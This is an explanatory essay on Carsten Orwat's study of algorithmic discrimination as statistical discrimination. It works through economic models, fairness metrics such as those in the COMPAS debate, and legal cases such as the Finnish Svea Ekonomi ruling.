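# Carsten Orwat on algorithmic discrimination as statistical discrimination

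## Orwat's study and the economics of statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination is the practice of judging a person by substitute information because the trait that matters is hard to observe. A lender cannot know whether an applicant will repay, so it goes by how other people of the same age or at the same address have behaved. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain why employers might treat two groups differently without disliking either. Carsten Orwat applies it to algorithms in *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study published in German in 2019 and in English in 2020. He considers the discrimination that comes from sorting people by algorithm to be mainly statistical.

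Orwat studied economics and has worked since 2000 at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe, according to IGI Global's author profile *Carsten Orwat*. Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency commissioned the study and paid for it with a grant, but the opinions are Orwat's own. He reviewed the literature between February 2018 and July 2019. The agency also helped him ask staff at its counterparts in other European countries about cases, working methods and legal powers. The study contains 47 examples, according to KIT's press release *The Risk of Being Discriminated by the Algorithm* (2019), ranging from hiring software and online loans to policing and the courts.

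Orwat chose these 47 cases by looking for problems and deliberately left out the many harmless uses of algorithms, so they are not a representative sample, and he does not claim they are. He also concedes that nobody could systematically record all the systems in use. In some of the cases a court found discrimination, in others researchers have only discussed a risk, and a few are included because they illustrate how an outsider could prove unequal treatment. The collection shows that certain failures happen and how they come about, but it cannot be used to determine how common they are or whether algorithms discriminate more than the people they replace.

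An assessor could follow the order of Orwat's chapters as a checklist, though he did not publish them as one. They cover what a system uses in place of the trait that matters, what goes wrong in its design and data, what harm remains if it is accurate, and whether the law applies to that harm.

### Differentiation and discrimination

Orwat starts with the neutral term "differentiation", which means sorting people into groups, or singling out individuals, and then treating them differently. The treatment may affect what information they see (such as a job advertisement shown only to some users), which products, loans or training places they get, what prices they pay or wages they earn, or how free they are, as when a system helps decide whom the police check. Organisations differentiate to manage risk, to earn more from some customers than from others, or for social reasons, as with student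 discounts, which few people object to.

Discrimination is much narrower. Orwat follows German and European usage, in which treatment is discriminatory only if it puts someone at a disadvantage, is connected with a protected characteristic, and lacks an objective justification. He warns that scholars writing in English often use "discrimination" for any distinction between people, including harmless or even beneficial ones. The economists discussed below mostly use the word in this broader sense.

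The law forbids disadvantaging people without justification on the basis of protected characteristics, but the list of these characteristics varies from law to law. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz, AGG), which mainly covers employment and access to goods and services, lists ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 3 of the German constitution adds language and political opinion but omits age. The provisions that Orwat tabulates from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, include health, genetic characteristics and trade union membership, but omit age and gender. None of these lists includes a person's current address or income.

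The AGG prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse on a protected ground, as when an employer turns away everyone over fifty because of their age. Indirect discrimination means using a criterion that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The person who chose the criterion need not have had the group in mind.

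### Taste and statistics

Before the 1970s, the leading economic account of discrimination came from Gary Becker, whose *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) traced it to taste. An employer with a taste for discrimination dislikes a group of workers and is willing to give up money to avoid them. The theory implies that discrimination should fade under strong competition, because employers without the dislike can hire the same workers at the lower wage and undercut their rivals. Following the legal scholar Gabriele Britz, Orwat broadens the category of taste-based discrimination to include some policies that rest on no statistics about the group, such as a maximum age for professors meant to open posts to younger candidates.

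Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, explained discrimination without assuming that employers dislike any group. He compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town who always dines outside the hotel without first looking into either option. The hotel meal would sometimes have been better, but the rule is still rational if finding out is costly enough and the traveller thinks the hotel restaurant is worse at least half the time. Similarly, an employer who believes that one group is less qualified on average, and who finds it costly to learn about individuals, can use skin colour or sex as a proxy for qualifications. Phelps allowed that the belief might come from experience with earlier employees or merely from prevailing opinion. Kenneth Arrow, who developed the idea independently, showed in 1973 how such beliefs can become self-fulfilling even when the groups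 start out alike.

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe the shared core of the theories as using observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that affect the outcome. This description is morally neutral and does not require the treatment to be unfair, or even disadvantageous.

### Phelps's model

Orwat cites Phelps but describes the idea only in words. The algebra is short and shows how much weight group membership carries in a decision. The version in Aigner and Cain (1977), *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, is the easiest to follow.

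Each applicant has a true level of skill that the employer cannot see. The employer sees a test score, which equals true skill plus a random error that averages zero. The employer also knows the applicant's group and the average skill in that group. If skill and error both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best estimate of the applicant's skill is

estimate = γ × test score + (1 − γ) × group mean

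where γ (gamma) is the reliability of the test:

γ = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance of the error)

γ ranges from 0 for a worthless test, where the employer can do no better than assign everyone the average of their group, to 1 for a perfect test, where the group mean drops out. Real tests lie in between, so a rational employer moves every score some way towards the group mean, and moves it further when the test is less reliable.

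Suppose that the average skill is 60 in one group and 50 in another, that γ is 0.5 for both, and that one applicant from each group scores 70 on the test. The employer estimates the first applicant's skill at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 and the second's at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. If the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 62, only the first applicant is hired, even though both have the same score. A member of the first group needs a score of at least 64 to be hired, while a member of the second needs at least 74.

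If the employer buys a better test, with a γ of 0.9, the estimates for the same two scores become 69 and 68, and both applicants pass. The group means have not changed, but the employer knows more about each person and so gives less weight to the group mean. The gap between the estimates equals (1 − γ) times the difference between the group means, so some of it remains as long as γ is below 1.

The model can produce unequal treatment even when the groups have the same average skill. Phelps also considered the case in which the test measures one group less accurately. Suppose both groups average 60, but γ is 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Two applicants who score 80, one from each group, then get estimates of 78 and 70, while two who score 40 get 42 and 50. The noisier test harms strong members of the second group and makes weak ones look better, but the higher estimates don't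 help the weak ones if the employer hires only from the top.

Economists disagree about whether the first case, with its unequal means, counts as discrimination. Aigner and Cain say it does not, because they define economic discrimination against a group as average pay out of proportion to average productivity, and in this case the two match. They would place the injustice earlier, in the schooling and training that gave one group the lower mean. Yet they also work out what the model implies for individuals. If two people each have a true skill of exactly 70 and γ is 0.5, the employer will on average rate the one from the first group at 65 and the one from the second at 60. An able member of the lower-scoring group therefore loses out to an equally able competitor, even though each group's average pay is in proportion to its average productivity. Aigner and Cain accept this and note that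 a legal definition of discrimination need not follow the economic one. Phelps himself did not mean to excuse the practice: "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

### What Orwat takes from the economists

Orwat defines statistical discrimination as the unjustified unequal treatment of people based on surrogate information, his term for proxies. He describes the same mechanism as economists do, in which a decision-maker cares about a main characteristic, such as ability at work, but finds it too expensive to assess for each person and relies on a less expensive proxy. Machine learning changes the form by replacing the single proxy with a model that uses many variables.

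His clearest illustration of the mechanism, taken from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, is a law firm's hiring rule that involves no computer. The firm wants to avoid hiring unsuitable people, but it is not obvious which qualities make a good lawyer. Some that clearly matter, like judgement, would take extensive testing, and even written expression, which a firm can test, costs money to assess. So the firm considers only applicants who finished in the top ten per cent of their year at a prestigious university. The example shows how ordinary the reasoning is, since class rank is a plausible guide to legal talent and is not a protected characteristic.

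He then divides statistical discrimination into direct and indirect forms, along the lines of the AGG. In the direct form, the proxy is itself a protected characteristic, as when an employer suspects a statistical link between ethnic origin and productivity and excludes people of a certain origin. (The English edition calls this "direct static discrimination", a misprint for "statistical".) In the indirect form, the proxy looks neutral but correlates with a protected characteristic. Orwat gives the example of part-time employment, which is more common among women, so an employer who marks it down disadvantages more women than men, even without considering gender.

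Orwat's concept of statistical discrimination is broader in one respect than the strict economic one. Aigner and Cain assume that employers judge group averages correctly, since competition should weed out those who keep getting them wrong. Orwat allows the link between proxy and trait to rest on surveys, experience or merely supposed experience. This makes the term more useful for describing real decisions, where people often act on unchecked hunches about groups, but it also means that using the term does not imply that the statistics are sound.

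In the study's Belgian case, which is a harder test of the definition, the energy supplier EDF Luminus refused to supply electricity to people in a certain postcode area because it believed many residents there paid badly. The company did not check individual solvency, so even solvent residents could not get a contract. Staff at Unia, the Belgian equality body, told Orwat about the case by email in November 2018, while the investigation was still open. He classes it as redlining, the practice of excluding whole neighbourhoods, named after red lines drawn on a map.

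The case illustrates judging by proxy very well, but it is incomplete as an example of discrimination in Orwat's own legal sense. He names no protected characteristic that correlates with the postcode, and he does not examine what justification the company might have had. A link with ethnic origin is plausible in many cities, but someone would have to show it for this postcode.

### Whether "unjustified" belongs in the definition

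The difficulty comes from Orwat's definition, which makes "unjustified" part of what statistical discrimination is. A few paragraphs later he writes that not every differentiation by statistical methods and surrogate information is discrimination in the legal sense, and that the justification has to be examined case by case. The two statements are compatible only if a practice is called "statistical discrimination" after someone has examined its justification and found it lacking. Knowing how the law firm or the electricity company decides would then not be enough to apply the term to them. Orwat's examples, however, mostly use the term to describe how people decide, as economists do.

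The choice affects his main claim. It is easy to show from the way algorithms work that they mostly judge people by easily obtained proxies. The claim that they mostly do so without justification is much stronger and would need a legal assessment of each case, which 47 short case descriptions cannot provide. The first reading is safer, and Orwat later moved towards it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (2024), he calls statistical discrimination a form of proxy discrimination, without describing it as "unjustified", and says that discrimination "can occur" if the proxies are protected characteristics or correlate with them.

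An earlier paper for the German parliament's technology assessment office, Kolleck and Orwat's *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* ("Possible discrimination by algorithmic decision systems and machine learning", 2020), introduces a broader, neutral term, statistical unequal treatment, for any rule that treats people differently by proxy. Age limits for driving and buying alcohol are examples, with age used as a proxy for a sense of responsibility. Age is also used as a proxy for weakening senses and slower reflexes in commercial pilots, who from 60 may fly only alongside younger colleagues and from 65 may not fly commercially at all. Some pilots of 66 surely see and react better than some of 50. Statistical discrimination is then statistical unequal treatment that lacks justification.

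Kolleck and Orwat explain why people tolerate the age limits. The aim is widely accepted, and the link between age and the trait seems evident. Age also changes over the course of everyone's life, unlike ethnic origin or religion. Judging people by proxy is troubling mainly when it involves characteristics that society considers especially worthy of protection and associates with present or past disadvantage. These reasons are sensible, but they explain why people accept the limits more than they justify them, and a majority can be comfortable with a rule that wrongs a few. Kolleck and Orwat also use their own terms loosely, calling the accepted age limits "age discrimination" in the same passage.

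Kolleck and Orwat's example of a teacher in Hannover falls between the clear cases. A mobile phone company refused him a contract because he lived in Linden-Nord, a district with below-average figures, although the credit agency it used had apparently rated him above average. Since that individual rating already existed, the usual excuse that individual information costs too much to collect looks weak. But an address is not a protected characteristic, and nothing in the example shows that the rule disadvantaged a protected group more than others. Kolleck and Orwat conclude only that refusing people credit merely because of where they live relies on a generalisation that at least needs justifying and may conflict with basic social values or the law.

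## Finding the causes in targets, data and proxies

A law firm that looks only at class rank relies on one proxy, and anyone can state the generalisation behind it and dispute it. In the machine-learning models that Orwat describes, many variables each carry a weight. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum:

score = weight 1 × variable 1 + weight 2 × variable 2 + …

A learning algorithm sets these weights, adjusting them until the scores match the outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on cases they held back, because a model can fit its training data too closely and predict badly elsewhere. In more complex models, the effect of one variable depends on the others, and the people who use these models may be unable to say what assumptions about a person lie behind a score.

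Using more variables could reduce discrimination. In Phelps's model, a better test lowers the weight of group membership, and Orwat mentions a similar hope that decision-makers with plenty of other data will have less reason to use gender or origin directly. But extra variables can improve a prediction either by adding information about the individual, as a better test does, or by jointly indicating the person's group, so that the model uses the group average without having group membership as an input. The model's accuracy does not show which has happened.

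### The target and its labels

Developers have to turn a purpose, such as finding good employees, into a quantity that a computer can calculate, called the target variable. If an employer measures quality by length of service, groups that change jobs more often, such as women in Orwat's example, will score badly even if they work just as well. Orwat also describes a screening tool for child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which predicted whether someone would report the same child again within two years or whether the authorities would remove the child from the family. Neither event is the same as abuse, and both depend on how neighbours, teachers and officials judge a family.

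The best evidence on targets comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to select patients, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Orwat had only an abstract of this research. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

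The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. This was because Black patients generated about $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they do not separate their effects.

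To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working algorithm would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital cannot know in advance. New models that the researchers trained by the same method on different targets give a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

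The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The doctors who made the final choice had corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same score.

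Developers also need labels, which are categories for sorting past cases, such as "repaid" and "not repaid". Orwat considers such labels less risky than "a good fit for the job", which depends on somebody's opinion. But labels that leave little room for interpretation can still be misleading. In the hospital case, a sum of money understated how ill Black patients were.

### Features and training data

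Developers next choose which variables, or features, the model may use. If they leave out one that matters mainly for a particular group, the remaining features describe its members too coarsely and the model makes more mistakes about them. An omission can also make a correct prediction dangerous. Orwat describes a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as more likely to survive than other pneumonia patients. They did survive more often in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, which the data did not record. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat as outpatients could have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk.

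Training data can be unrepresentative because some people use a service less than others, because the developers bought cheap data, or because privacy rules prevented them from collecting better data. Police records may over-represent heavily patrolled areas, because officers record more offences there. They may also reflect unlawful policing. In a study of 13 American jurisdictions that Orwat summarises, nine had used predictive policing systems during periods of unlawful police practices. Even data that describe the past correctly can mislead if circumstances have changed, for instance if women's incomes have since risen.

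Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example of biased training data. According to the media report Orwat relies on, Amazon began developing software in 2014 to find and rate CVs on the web. It trained the software on CVs from the previous ten years, most of them from men, and the software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or the names of two all-female schools. Developers adjusted the software but could not be sure that it would not disadvantage women in other ways. Staff looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them completely. The team broke up in 2017.

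The small number of women in the data does not fully explain this result. If few women had applied but Amazon had hired them as often as men, nothing in the data would have led a model trained to predict hiring to mark down the word "women's". The word would lower the score if applicants whose CVs contained it had been hired less often, or if the software rated applicants by their resemblance to existing staff. Orwat does not say which of these happened, and they would need different repairs. Adding more women's CVs would help if the software rated resemblance, but it would not help with past hiring decisions if the added CVs came with the same unfavourable decisions.

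### Proxies that survive deletion

Removing the protected characteristic from the data often fails to prevent discrimination. Suppose that two groups have 500 applicants each, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in district X. A company that rejects everyone from district X turns away 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second, although its rule does not mention group membership. Deleting the "group" column from the data would not change any of these decisions, and it would make the disparity harder to discover. Whether the rule is unlawful depends on how the company can justify it.

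The problem grows with the number of variables. In this example, guessing that an applicant from district X belongs to the first group is right 80% of the time. A second characteristic, such as shopping at a certain chain, might also be shared by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. If it is unrelated to district within each group, 320 people in the first group and 20 in the second have both characteristics, and the same guess is right for 94% of them. A model with hundreds of variables can contain many such combinations, and they may go unnoticed.

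Orwat describes a test of this remedy in which researchers removed first names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from 397,340 online biographies and used machine learning to assign people to occupations. The software's accuracy still differed between men and women, and the differences followed the existing gender imbalance in each occupation.

### Reuse, ratings and weak incentives

A model can also cause harm when an organisation uses it on people unlike those in its training data, or for a decision it was not designed for. This makes the trade in ready-made systems risky, because a buyer may know little about the people in the training data.

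Much of the data on online platforms comes from users rating one another. One study in Orwat's collection covered 13,500 profiles on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two marketplaces for small jobs. On Fiverr, Black workers received fewer reviews and lower ratings. On TaskRabbit, the order of search results correlated with gender and ethnic origin. The researchers suspected that the ranking algorithm relied on biased reviews but could not confirm this. The evidence about the taxi platform Uber is weaker. Researchers argued that drivers could lose work if prejudiced passengers rated them badly, but they lacked the company data to check.

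Any of the faults described so far could also be used to hide deliberate discrimination. An employer who wanted to exclude a group could choose training data known to be biased, or infer a protected characteristic from other data, and then claim to have used only neutral variables. Orwat presents this as a possibility and does not link it to any of his cases.

Organisations that mean no harm may still have little reason to look for faults. Orwat gives three reasons why the market may not correct a discriminatory system, drawing on the legal scholar Pauline Kim. The system may be accurate enough that nobody questions it, its own effects may confirm its predictions, or it may be profitable because it discriminates. The hospital algorithm illustrates the first reason, because cost looked like an effective proxy for health by the usual measures of prediction. The manufacturer cooperated once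 it learned of the problem, but it took outside researchers with unusually complete data to find it.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness standards

Better targets and data can fix a lot, but some disagreements about fairness remain. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Orwat also uses it as an example of reuse, since its makers intended it for probation decisions and some states later used it in sentencing. In 2016, ProPublica journalists compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants had a high-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The maker, then called Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants with similar scores were equally likely to be arrested again.

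Both sides described the data correctly but used different standards. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the maker's standard predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people rated high risk reoffend in each group. That share is the score's precision. ProPublica's standard is error rate balance. It requires equal false-positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) and equal miss rates (the share of reoffenders rated low risk). These quantities are linked by

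false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

where the base rate is the share of the group that reoffends. If two groups have different base rates and the same precision, their false-positive and miss rates cannot both be equal, unless the predictions are perfect.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both. In the first group the base rate is 50%:

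- 500 people reoffend, and the score identifies 300 of them.
- A precision of 0.6 means that it rates 500 people high risk in total, 200 of them wrongly.
- The false-positive rate is 200 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 40%.

In the second group the base rate is 30%:

- 300 people reoffend, and the score identifies 180 of them.
- It rates 300 people high risk in total, 120 of them wrongly.
- The false-positive rate is 120 out of 700 non-reoffenders, or 17%.

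The score here does not use group membership, and a high-risk rating means the same in both groups. Yet people in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get that rating as their counterparts in the second.

Lowering the first group's false-positive rate to 17% at the same precision would mean missing about 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%. Raising the second group's false-positive rate to 40% would reduce its precision to 39%, so a high-risk rating would no longer mean the same for both groups. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the Broward County data, where the base rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. She thinks giving up equal precision may sometimes be the better choice. One way is to set a different cut-off for each group, which means treating people with the same score differently because of their race.

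*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that an error in how the journalists built their Broward County data set raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects the false-positive rates. Chouldechova used the same processed data, so her base rates are probably too high as well, but her result requires only that base rates differ between groups.

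A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than offences. In the statistics Chouldechova cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured gap in base rates between groups will be larger or smaller than the true gap, and adjusting cut-offs can't correct that.

Which error matters more depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the difference in their false-positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero or twelve months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about 2.6 months more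 than white defendants who would not reoffend. In the hospital programme, by contrast, a high score brought extra help, so the harm fell on sick people whose scores were too low.

Orwat concludes that the choice between fairness standards is political, and that computer scientists or the organisations using a system should not make it alone. He adds that all these measures take the use of the system for granted. A court could satisfy whichever standard it chose and still face the question of whether to sentence people by such scores at all. (His study also misreports the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not find that the use of COMPAS violated due process.)

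### Which cases fit the framing

Orwat writes in one place that algorithmic discrimination is "mainly" statistical and in another that the risks "often" have this character, but he does not count the cases. COMPAS and credit scores fit well, because they are used to predict how a person will behave from how other people behaved. The hospital algorithm fits too, though its misleading proxy was the thing predicted rather than one of the inputs. A study in his collection describes how, as algorithms took over American mortgage lending, discrimination shifted from the prejudice of loan officers to the improper use of statistical proxies, while Black and Latino borrowers paid as large an interest premium as before.

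Face recognition fits the definition of statistical discrimination less well, because the software measures some faces less accurately than others rather than judging people by a group average. In a 2018 test of three commercial systems, the error rate was 20.6% for women and 8.1% for men, and 19.2% for darker and 11.8% for lighter skin. Several makers improved their systems afterwards, so these figures are out of date. This kind of failure resembles the case in Phelps's model where a test is noisier for one group, but his employer knows about the noise and gives such scores less weight, while a police officer who trusts a false match makes no such adjustment.

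Prejudiced ratings combine taste-based and statistical discrimination. A customer who marks down a Black worker out of dislike discriminates by taste, and a platform that then uses the rating as a proxy for the quality of the work discriminates statistically. Because the rating is wrong about the group, this violates Aigner and Cain's assumption that employers judge group averages correctly. Often the evidence does not show which kind of discrimination occurred. In an experiment on the rental platform Airbnb, hosts accepted 50% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42% from guests with African American-sounding names, but the researchers could not tell whether dislike or beliefs about risk explained the gap.

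Some cases fit neither category. An advertisement for careers in science and technology, placed on Facebook in 191 countries, reached 20% more men than women, although women were more likely to click on it. The researchers attributed this to the platform's automatic auctions, where women's attention cost more, so the advertisement lost more of the auctions for women. Such a gap could arise without anyone disliking women or holding any belief about their suitability for the work.

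## Judging the risks that remain when an algorithm is accurate

Orwat argues that some risks come from differentiation itself and would remain even if developers fixed every fault described so far. Treating people according to a prediction can wrong them or harm society even when the predictions are good. He names six of these risks: injustice by generalisation, accumulating disadvantage, conflict with social policy, treatment of people as mere means, loss of self-presentation (a person's influence over how others see them), and the structural advantage of those who run the systems.

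Orwat compares these risks to what economists call externalities, harms that fall on other people and that the decision-maker therefore doesn't take into account. In his view, better algorithms and data are "of no help" against these risks, and only political decisions about which differentiations to allow can address them. That claim is too strong for injustice by generalisation, because a more precise model can reduce it, though not remove it.

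### Injustice by generalisation

A default rate describes a group, but each member will either repay or not. Orwat, following the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, objects that decision-makers use such rates as if every member had the characteristic being measured, so the rates work like stereotypes.

Orwat takes the idea of injustice by generalisation from Britz's *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit versus Generalisierung* ("Individual justice versus generalisation", 2008), a study of the limits the German constitution sets on statistical discrimination. As he presents the argument, the people wronged are those who differ from most others with the same proxy. For example, a worker who has passed an age limit but can still do the job has to stop, while an equally able younger colleague carries on. Article 3 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law, so this difference in treatment needs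 a justification. Showing that most people above the age limit are less able is not enough, because the worker objects to being treated like them.

Britz accepts that a generalisation can be lawful. A rule based on one has to serve a legitimate purpose, help to achieve it, be necessary for it, and do no harm out of proportion to it. The harm depends largely on what the person loses. A wrong prediction that keeps someone in prison or out of a profession does far more harm than one that keeps someone from seeing a shoe advertisement.

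Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose profile has an expected default rate above 25%. A thousand applicants share a profile with a rate of 30%, so the lender refuses them all, including the 700 who would have repaid. It then buys a finer model, which splits them into 500 people with a rate of 10% and 500 with a rate of 50%. The lender now accepts the first group and refuses the second, which still includes 250 people who would have repaid.

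Both models are accurate in the sense that the default rates they give are correct. The finer model reduces the number of creditworthy people refused from 700 to 250, a large gain from a purely technical improvement. But the number would reach zero only if the lender could predict perfectly what each person will do. The remaining 250 may also find it harder to contest their refusals, since the lender can now point to a default rate of 50% instead of 30%.

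### The Svea Ekonomi case

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, but the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company first told him it did not have to justify the decision, then said it had relied on a score from an outside service. The company admitted that such scores can differ significantly from an applicant's own circumstances and may seem unfair.

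Svea Ekonomi found no default by the man in its own records or in a national register of payment defaults, and it did not ask about his income. It also consulted the score, which depended on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. The scoring service had worked out how common poor credit histories were in each group and gave points accordingly, so men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

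Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. According to Orwat's summary of the judgment, the lender argued that unequal treatment is permissible if it is based on legislation and pursues an acceptable aim by proportionate means. It said that it had complied with the law on credit data and that the supervisory authority had raised no objection. It also argued that credit tied to a single online purchase has to be fast and automatic, so the lender cannot check salary or tax certificates.

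The tribunal rejected the defence in a decision that the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) dates to 21 March 2018. The tribunal considered the method disproportionate and found direct multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. It added that assumptions drawn from other people's data were not an acceptable reason for refusing the applicant, particularly if he had no chance to show what he could actually pay.

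Orwat writes that the tribunal fined Svea Ekonomi 100,000 euros, but leaves out that the fine was conditional. The lender had to pay only if it did not change its practice within six months, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Its country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that the company would appeal. He said its decisions rested on an overall assessment of the individual and that similar scoring was very common in the industry. AlgorithmWatch reports that the company did not appeal and the ruling became final. In a separate case in 2019, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman also objected to the company's upper age limit for credit, because age alone does not show whether people are able or willing to pay.

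The case illustrates injustice by generalisation well, because the lender gave group averages more weight than the man's own clean record. It also shows that victims need not belong to a group usually seen as disadvantaged, since the score counted against men and speakers of the majority language. But the case does not fully test Orwat's claim about accurate algorithms, because at least one of the four proxies may have been worthless. According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal thought that nobody could infer ability to pay from place of residence, even with statistical methods. The man's clean record also does not prove that he would have repaid.

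### How disadvantages accumulate

A wrong refusal does little damage if the next lender approves the applicant. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse a quarter of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three will refuse only 1.6% of creditworthy applicants (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). If they all buy the same score and use the same cut-off, they will all refuse the same 25%. Someone who then cannot borrow for a training course or a move to a better job market may also get a worse assessment from the next system.

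Orwat also notes that an automated rule affects everyone the system processes, while a prejudiced clerk affects only the people who come to that desk. In *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde* (2024, "Algorithmic differentiation and discrimination from the perspective of human dignity"), he asks whether this wider reach could cancel out the benefit of replacing prejudiced people with less biased systems. The answer would depend on error rates and market shares, which he does not estimate.

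Disadvantage can also spread when one organisation uses another's ratings as data. In a study that Orwat describes, Altenburger and Ho compared Yelp reviews with official inspections and complaints in New York and in King County, Washington. Reviewers had rated Asian restaurants disproportionately badly. If health authorities used these reviews to predict which restaurants needed an inspection, customers' prejudice would influence public enforcement. This example depends on biased data, which Orwat treats elsewhere as a technical fault, so it shows how an error spreads rather than how an accurate system does harm.

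Accurate predictions can still do harm when people adjust to the treatment they expect. Orwat, again following Britz, warns that members of a group may stop investing in their skills if they think employers will ignore them. Kenneth Arrow's account of self-fulfilling beliefs explains how. Suppose that training costs a worker 10 and brings in 20 if an employer rewards it. Workers in a group that employers trust have an 80% chance of the reward, so training is worth 16 to them on average and they train. Workers in a distrusted group have a 40% chance, so training is worth only 8 and most of them don't train. Employers then find fewer trained workers in the distrusted group, as they expected.

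Anyone who tested the employers' belief against the data would find it correct, even though the belief itself had produced the difference between the groups. This happens only when employers cannot easily see who has trained, because otherwise they could reward every trained worker regardless of group. A cheap and reliable certificate of training would weaken the effect.

### Social policy, dignity and power

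Societies sometimes choose not to differentiate between people even when doing so would be accurate and profitable. Orwat mentions health and car insurance, where charging everyone according to their risk can conflict with social goals. His other reasons include making up for past injustice, avoiding the spread of negative stereotypes, and keeping credit and jobs open to members of a disadvantaged group, who need them to improve their position. He worries that automation makes differentiation cheap enough to spread into areas where people used to receive equal treatment, without anyone having decided that it should.

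The concern about treating people as mere means comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we may use other people for our own ends, but never only as a means to them. In Orwat's reading, respecting people means treating them in a way they can reasonably agree or disagree with, so they must know what is happening and why. A company that cannot explain its own model can give a rejected applicant no reason beyond the score. Its staff may also feel less responsible when they deal with the applicant through a computer. But the technology is not always why applicants get no explanation. Svea Ekonomi's score used four ordinary variables, which the company could have explained when the man first asked.

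Loss of self-presentation means losing the chance to influence how others see you. An applicant in a job interview can notice a bad impression and try to correct it, but someone whom a system has already sorted by a statistical profile cannot. Orwat follows Britz in distinguishing an external and an internal side to this loss. Externally, people depend on being seen favourably because others decide on that basis whether to offer them a contract. Internally, people need some say in their own image to regard their personality as freely chosen.

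In the 2019 study, this argument rests mainly on the right to free development of one's personality. The 2024 chapter connects it to human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution declares inviolable. Orwat traces the connection through decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1969 the court held that the state may not register and catalogue a person's entire personality as if the person were a thing. In 1983 it recognised a right to control the disclosure and use of one's personal data. A 2019 decision applied this right to relations between private parties and gave individuals a substantial say in what others attribute to them. If a private company has a dominant position similar to the state's, its duties can come close to the state's.

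In the parallel English article, Orwat concludes that even accurate profiles are a problem if they override people's control over their image. The argument is most persuasive for systems that infer emotions, character or political views from large amounts of data. It is weaker for an ordinary credit score, because nobody has an obvious right to seem more creditworthy than they are. Someone with many unpaid debts also loses control over a lender's impression of them, but few people would call that a violation of dignity.

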